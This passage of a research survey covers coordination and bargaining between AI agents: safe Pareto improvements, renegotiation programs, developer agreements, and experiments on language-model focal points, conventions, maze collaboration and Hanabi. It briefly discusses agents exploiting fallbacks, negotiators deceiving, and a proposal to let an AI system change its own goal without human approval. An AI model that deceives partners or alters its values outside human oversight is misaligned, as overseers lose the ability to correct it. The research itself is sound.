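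The last assumption is doubtful if a developer trains a new agent for the new game. In the lever game, separate self-play runs reached different equilibria even though the game had not changed. A safer method would be to keep the agent trained on the original game and translate its choices, so that "demand with an army" becomes "demand without one".

Some SPIs require only one side to commit. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that choose between projects and share a resource. One robot is tempted to steal the resource, so the other controls access tightly, which makes both less efficient. The first robot's owner can forbid stealing while telling the robot to value the remaining outcomes as it valued the old ones. The other robot then has no reason to control access, and the robots choose between projects as before.

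Finding an SPI can be hard in large games. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists, under their assumptions about play, is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they prove a similar result for deriving SPIs from arbitrary assumptions about how the outcomes of different games correspond. Binding instructions may also be hard to verify before play, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies SPIs that use commitments others can check afterwards.

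### Renegotiating a failed outcome

Principals still need a reason to accept a safe Pareto improvement, even though it cannot leave them worse off than their default strategies would. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this in games between programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives 1 and 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

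Each assistant has a default program, which may insist on its principal's favourite slot. A renegotiation program adds these steps:

1. It checks whether the partner's program also renegotiates.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do together.
3. Each side's renegotiation rule replaces a bad outcome with one that is at least as good for both.
4. If both rules give the same replacement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

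If both rules replace a mismatch with slot 3, two stubborn assistants get 1 each instead of 0.

A principal might worry that a partner will demand more from an agent that is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming each principal expects that, if renegotiation fails, the partner's program will treat a renegotiating program exactly as it would treat that program's default. They also assume that a principal who expects to do equally well either way will renegotiate. Under these assumptions, every principal is willing to use some renegotiation program.

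The principals may still insist on different replacements, which brings back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single outcome. The set can depend on the partner's program, so a program can offer a modest outcome to a stubborn partner without losing a better deal with a generous one. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The principals have to agree on this rule, but they are indifferent to which one they use because each can adjust its set to compensate.

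They prove that, under similar assumptions about beliefs, principals are always willing to use programs that guarantee each of them its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, this is 1 for each. In the concert game, it is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. The players could reach exactly those averages with a public lottery that gives B, S and a mismatch a probability of 1/3 each:

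$$\tfrac{1}{3}(4, 1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0, 0) = (2, 1)$$

Deliberately missing a third of the concerts is wasteful, but two agents that both refuse to concede would otherwise miss them all. Each player gets as much as it would by conceding completely, so it risks nothing by offering this fallback. No stronger guarantee is possible in general. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players with partly conflicting interests can always hold beliefs that leave them with only this payoff.

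The main practical obstacle is that the programs must read each other precisely and predict how each would have responded to a different partner. That is possible for short programs, but a trained neural network has no explicit bargaining rule in its code.

A trusted third party could replace some of this mutual inspection. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), agents may delegate their decision to a mediator, which calculates what each would have received if nobody had delegated. It then maximises the total payoff of the agents that delegated without making any of them worse off. In simulations, learning agents earned more in total with the mediator than without it. However, the mediator needs to know everyone's payoffs, and maximising the total favours the utilitarian rule.

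The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, has since published a research agenda on SPIs. One of its proposals is simulated conflict, in which agents that fail to agree accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Another is a surrogate goal, which a principal gives its agent so that partners direct any threats at something the principal does not otherwise care about. The agent makes the same concessions as before, but a threat does less harm if a partner carries it out.

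The agenda also explains how an SPI could backfire. An agent that expects little harm from a failed negotiation may demand more. For example, it might demand 60% of a disputed resource because it expects partners to accept the SPI, when it would have demanded only 50% had it known its partner would refuse. If the partner does refuse, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves open exactly which limits on demands partners would require before taking part. It also says that the set-based program of DiGiovanni and colleagues needs revision because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

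### Agreements between developers

Developers could avoid relying on these methods by agreeing on a target before training. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges compares two ways to do this. Developers can build separate systems with compatible features, such as a shared welfare function, or build one joint system. Torges focuses mainly on future systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if bargaining between them fails, but the comparison also applies to less powerful agents.

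An agreement on a shared welfare function would have to include rules for identifying and punishing defections. Developers probably could not write the function into a learned policy, so Torges expects them to agree on rewards, training environments or restrictions on what the agents can learn. They could also give the same instructions to the people who rate their agents' behaviour. Developers would still need to test their agents together, because training does not always maximise the welfare function.

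Torges expects such an agreement to be easy to enforce, because a developer that departs from it also harms itself. This is true in the concert game, where nobody gains from a mismatch. It is less convincing in games like the asymmetric Coin Game, where an agent can gain by taking more than the agreed rule allows, so the developers would have to monitor compliance.

In a joint system, one agent acts for both principals, so there is no bargaining between agents. A joint system is also harder to back out of. For these reasons, Torges considers it preferable from an altruistic point of view. But the principals still have to decide how the system should weigh their interests, and two separate teams have to work under common management. Companies that use agents to negotiate with each other would also have to reveal what each deal is worth to them, which gives them a reason to lie.

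Torges therefore expects these costs to push developers toward compatible systems, except perhaps when there are only a few private developers and they take the risk very seriously. Precedent also favors compatible systems. Industries routinely agree on technical standards, but Torges knows of no case in which parties merged or built a single system to solve a coordination problem. Antitrust law may restrict either kind of agreement between competitors.

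Choosing the agreement is itself a bargaining problem, because each welfare function favours some parties over others. If one developer is clearly ahead and commits publicly to a rule, the others do best to adopt it. If several developers choose at the same time, they may choose different rules. If they release new versions repeatedly, each has a reason to hold out for the rule it prefers, hoping the others will give way.

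Torges nevertheless thinks that developers are better placed than their future systems to agree on a rule. Developers do not yet know which rule will benefit them, but they know that a breakdown would be bad for everyone, so they are closer to a situation where any shared choice will do. A more capable system could calculate which rule favours it and bargain for that one. This argument is strongest for general-purpose agents that will face many kinds of negotiation. A company that trains an agent only to sell its products already knows it prefers rules that favour sellers.

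If developers don't see the need for an agreement, other arrangements could still make their systems compatible. Torges suggests tournaments in which different laboratories' agents play together before release, and mandatory tests of each new system with existing ones. Mandatory tests would lead later developers to adapt to the first system on the market, which could encourage firms to release early so that their preferred rule becomes the standard.

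The Center on Long-Term Risk asks AI companies to avoid ruling out SPIs by accident, which is less than a full agreement. It plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It also warns that banning an AI system from changing its own values without human approval could prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available. The Center suggests an exception for that case, which it expects to add very little risk. Companies may reasonably hesitate, because they would have to trust the system to judge both that the new goal is a genuine surrogate and that no human is available.

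## Language-model agents from different developers

Agents may have enough in common to coordinate even if their developers have agreed on nothing. Most experiments so far have used agents that learn a single game from scratch and cannot talk to each other. Language-model agents learn from much of the same text, so they share names for things and some ideas about which option stands out. They can also talk to each other before they act.

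Self-play scores also mean something different for these agents. A reinforcement learner practises the game with its self-play partner, and the two develop conventions that only they share. Two copies of a language model usually have not practised the task together, so they have fewer private conventions that an unfamiliar partner could misread, but they may also work together badly.

### Focal points from shared text

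*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a driving experiment in which copies of GPT-3.5 rarely clashed until the experimenters trained them on opposite driving rules from different countries. Developers also train their models further on their own data, which can override what the models originally had in common.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested focal points with 28 multiple-choice questions on which players try to choose the same answer as a partner without communicating. The questions came from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main tests used seven open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss families, all released by 2025.

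The models did not play live games. Aharon and colleagues collected their answers and calculated how often two of them would agree. If $m_j$ of $n$ answers pick option $j$, and there are $k$ options, the normalised coordination index is

$$\text{NCI} = k \sum_{j} \frac{m_j(m_j - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The sum is the probability that two answers drawn at random agree. With five options, random choice gives an index of about 1 and perfect agreement gives 5. When the instructions asked players to coordinate, the averages were:

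| Questions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from the same family thus agreed with each other about as often as people did, or more often. Agreement was lower when Aharon and colleagues combined the families.

A combined index can be high even when models from different developers never agree with each other. Suppose one developer's model always picks the first of five options, another's always picks the second, and each supplies half of the answers. Two answers drawn at random agree about half the time, which gives an index of 2.5, higher than the human score in either city. The index is weak evidence about cross-play because it counts repeated answers from one model as agreement between players.

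The models' choices are another reason for caution. In one question, the options are Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly choose Florida, while the models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so two agents may not match if they see the list in different orders. In another question, the options are the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People trying to guess a partner's choice mostly pick 2000, but many models pick 1979 because it is the only prime number. More reasoning did not help GPT-oss-120B, which often wrote a longer justification and still chose the first option.

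A shared prompt telling the models that they and their partner came from the city in question did help. It raised the index for the Qwen models from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham, and the Llama models also improved. But developers would have to agree to use such a prompt, as they would with the coordination-friendly definition that Hayler and colleagues tested.

What is salient to models also differs from what is salient to people. Mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with human answers lowered the human index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the city prompt, the index fell by 0.09 and 0.49.

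### Conventions that form in a population

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) studies language-model agents that interact many times and remember what happened. The agents develop shared conventions without anybody imposing them. A population may also favour one convention even though its members show no preference in their first interaction.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Two agents choose between A and B, and at first each is equally likely to choose either. Once they match, they keep their choice, but after a mismatch each chooses A with probability 0.6. They match on A in 25% of first rounds and on B in another 25%. In the remaining half, they eventually settle on A with probability

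$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.69$$

Overall, they settle on A about 60% of the time, although a test of their first choices would find no bias.

A developer who tests an agent only on its own could therefore miss the convention it is likely to adopt once deployed with others. If two developers' models react differently to failed rounds, groups of their agents might settle on different conventions and then clash when they meet. The paper reports that the collective bias also appears with other prompts and labels, and in models without fine-tuning.

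### Talking before acting

Agents that can talk may not need a common training target. In the lever game, one player could name a lever and the other could pull it, as long as both use the same name for it.

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested whether models can establish a common language as they work. Two agents receive maps of the same 6 × 6 maze, each with about half the cells hidden, and must agree on every move. They can talk in any format for up to 50 turns. If the shortest route has length $a$ and the agents finish at distance $b$ from the goal, their score is

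$$\frac{a - b}{a}$$

A score of 1 means that they reached the goal, and 0 means that they got no closer to it.

Of the 32 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, most could at least partly solve the mazes alone, but nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies working together averaged 0.39 and reached the goal in only 1% of attempts.

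In one failed attempt, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as (row, column), and a second copy of Grok 3 read them as (column, row). The misunderstanding was not immediately obvious because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order. The order is an arbitrary convention, and even two copies of one model chose differently.

Davidson and colleagues also paired models from four developers. Each row shows the model that opened the conversation, and each column shows its partner:

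| Opening model | With Grok 3 Mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The four same-model pairs average 0.67, and the twelve mixed pairs average 0.74. Claude's score with its copy is misleadingly low because the two sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring program could not handle. Without Claude, same-model pairs average 0.74 and mixed pairs 0.75, so mixing developers still doesn't lower the average.

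Some weaker models did score lower when paired with a model from another developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.36 and 0.39 with their own copies, but 0.32 or 0.28 together, depending on which spoke first. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.71 and 0.61 with Flash-Lite, which is from the same developer, but 0.58 and 0.47 with GPT-4.1 mini. Since the two weaker models did about equally well with their own copies, this suggests that models from the same family sometimes understand each other better.

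Which model speaks first can matter more than whether the models share a developer. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In its opening message, o3 proposed a coordinate system, stated its starting position and asked for the missing cells. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's less precise style. Two weaker agents also did substantially better when o3 wrote a single opening message and they continued without it.

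Across 53 pairings, agents that shared their maps and agreed on the start and goal tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models, after accounting for model strength and family. These results are observational and rely on language models' labels of the conversations, so they do not prove that sharing maps and agreeing on the start and goal caused the higher scores.

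Developers could agree on a message format instead of leaving their agents to work one out. Google's A2A protocol, for example, standardises how agents communicate. Davidson and colleagues doubt that such protocols will be enough, because nobody can plan for every situation or force other parties to comply. They expect larger losses in real work than in mazes, though the maze experiments do not test this. Coding agents that can each see only some of the files would have to agree on folder structure, coding style and package versions.

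*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) pairs GPT-4.1 nano, a weak model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and tests each pair in both orders. The coordination penalty for each pair was generally below the average of the penalties the two models had when working with copies of themselves, and closer to the stronger model's. The pair with GPT-5, the only one from a single developer, did not visibly differ from the others, but one such pair is too few to detect an effect of model family.

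Agents also need time to communicate. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) used a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the instructions for defusing it. The clock keeps running while the models write, so a long explanation can lose the game. None of the models, which came from five families, defused a bomb in real time, whereas nine out of ten human pairs defused an entry-level one. Models spent a larger part of the game communicating when their partner was a different model.

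Every team failed in the real-time setting, so success rates there cannot show whether mixing models made performance worse. The models also struggled when they had a single puzzle and unlimited time to think. They often failed to notice ambiguous or implausible information from their partner and rarely recovered from mistakes. A common training target would not fix these weaknesses.

### Hanabi with language models

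Language models playing Hanabi cannot talk freely and have to rely on hints, as reinforcement learners do. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. The only mixed teams combined xAI's Grok 3 Mini with OpenAI's o4-mini, both from 2025. Each agent had to keep its own notes on what the players knew.

Teams of only Grok 3 Mini agents averaged 14.9 out of 25, and teams of only o4-mini agents averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored in between. In the five-player game, replacing one o4-mini agent with Grok 3 Mini added about 1.7 points. Ramesh and colleagues contrast these results with those of traditional reinforcement learners, which often score far lower with unfamiliar partners than with the partners they trained with. They call the evidence preliminary because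 it comes from one pair of models.

The mixed teams may have avoided a large loss because neither model relied much on conventions. Level-1 off-belief learning, which uses only what hints literally reveal, scored 20.9 in two-player Hanabi. The best language models in Ramesh and colleagues' tests averaged only about 15 to 18, even though teams kept their points when a third mistake ended the game. These models could improve a lot by using literal information better before conventions become the main limit on their scores. As they improve, they might also develop stronger habits that unfamiliar partners misread.

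The models already played differently when given the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had made two mistakes, then became cautious, while Grok 3 Mini consistently avoided mistakes. Ramesh and colleagues expect that different models will need to converge on compatible strategies to cooperate reliably.

Reinforcement learners can also use text as a common format. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) introduces R3D2, an agent that receives the game as text. A single R3D2 agent can play in teams of different sizes and with agents trained for other team sizes, whereas many earlier agents could play only the two-player game. Ramesh and colleagues cite R3D2 self-play scores of at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five. A common text format lets agents trained on different versions of the game play together, but they may still interpret the same hint differently.

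### When the agents want different outcomes

Neither agent has a reason to lie in the maze or in Hanabi, but Davidson and colleagues point out that negotiators often have reasons to withhold information or deceive. Even if an agent honestly announced which outcome it intended to insist on, that would not settle a bargaining problem, because its partner might insist on another.

A focal point can still help the agents divide what they both want. Aharon and colleagues used the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players have places on a board with valuable disks on it. Without talking, each player assigns every disk to one of the players. If they agree on a disk, its owner gets the full value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Any division without disagreements is an equilibrium, so five disks give $2^5 = 32$ equilibria. Giving each disk to the nearer player is an obvious way to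 choose one.

Aharon and colleagues compared a language model's choices with recorded choices by people. When the model was the first player, it earned 29.1 points and the people earned 31.7. When people played both sides, they earned 23.8 and 27.6. Two players who claimed every disk would each have lost 20.8. The model's results were close to those of a strategy that always gives disks to the nearer player.

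Both players can use the same simple standard, distance on the board, to divide the disks. In a business negotiation, one agent might consider it fair to split the profit equally and another to split it according to each side's costs. This is the same kind of disagreement as one over which welfare function to use, and distance on a board cannot settle it. The experiment also paired the model with people, so it does not show how two developers' agents would divide the disks.

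### Training with other developers' models in mind

A developer could include other companies' models among the partners its agent trains with, as in the population methods for reinforcement learners. Ramesh and colleagues did something more limited, training Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on records of Hanabi games played by other developers' models.

One version learned to imitate games played by o3 and Grok 3 Mini, which raised its score by about 21%. A second version was trained with reinforcement learning on about 6,000 samples of o3's play, with rewards based on another language model's ratings of the possible moves. With the prompt that listed what players could deduce, its score rose by 7.5 points, to about two and a half times the original. Its win rate also rose from about 61% to about 72% in a guessing game where ten agents have to reach a target sum without seeing each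 other's guesses.

The training therefore improved cooperation beyond Hanabi, but it did not prepare the model for a live partner, because a recorded player cannot react to a new teammate's mistakes or adapt to its habits. Imitating o3 might help the model work with o3, since Yu and colleagues found that Hanabi agents do better with strangers who resemble their training partners. It might also make the model less compatible with models that play differently. Ramesh and colleagues did not test the trained model in a team with o3 or Grok 3 Mini.

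Another company's model can behave differently under a different prompt, which would complicate live training with it. For example, o4-mini discarded cards more often when its prompt included strategy advice and a list of possible cards. A developer would have to train its agent with several versions of the model and several prompts, or risk preparing it for a partner it never encounters in deployment.
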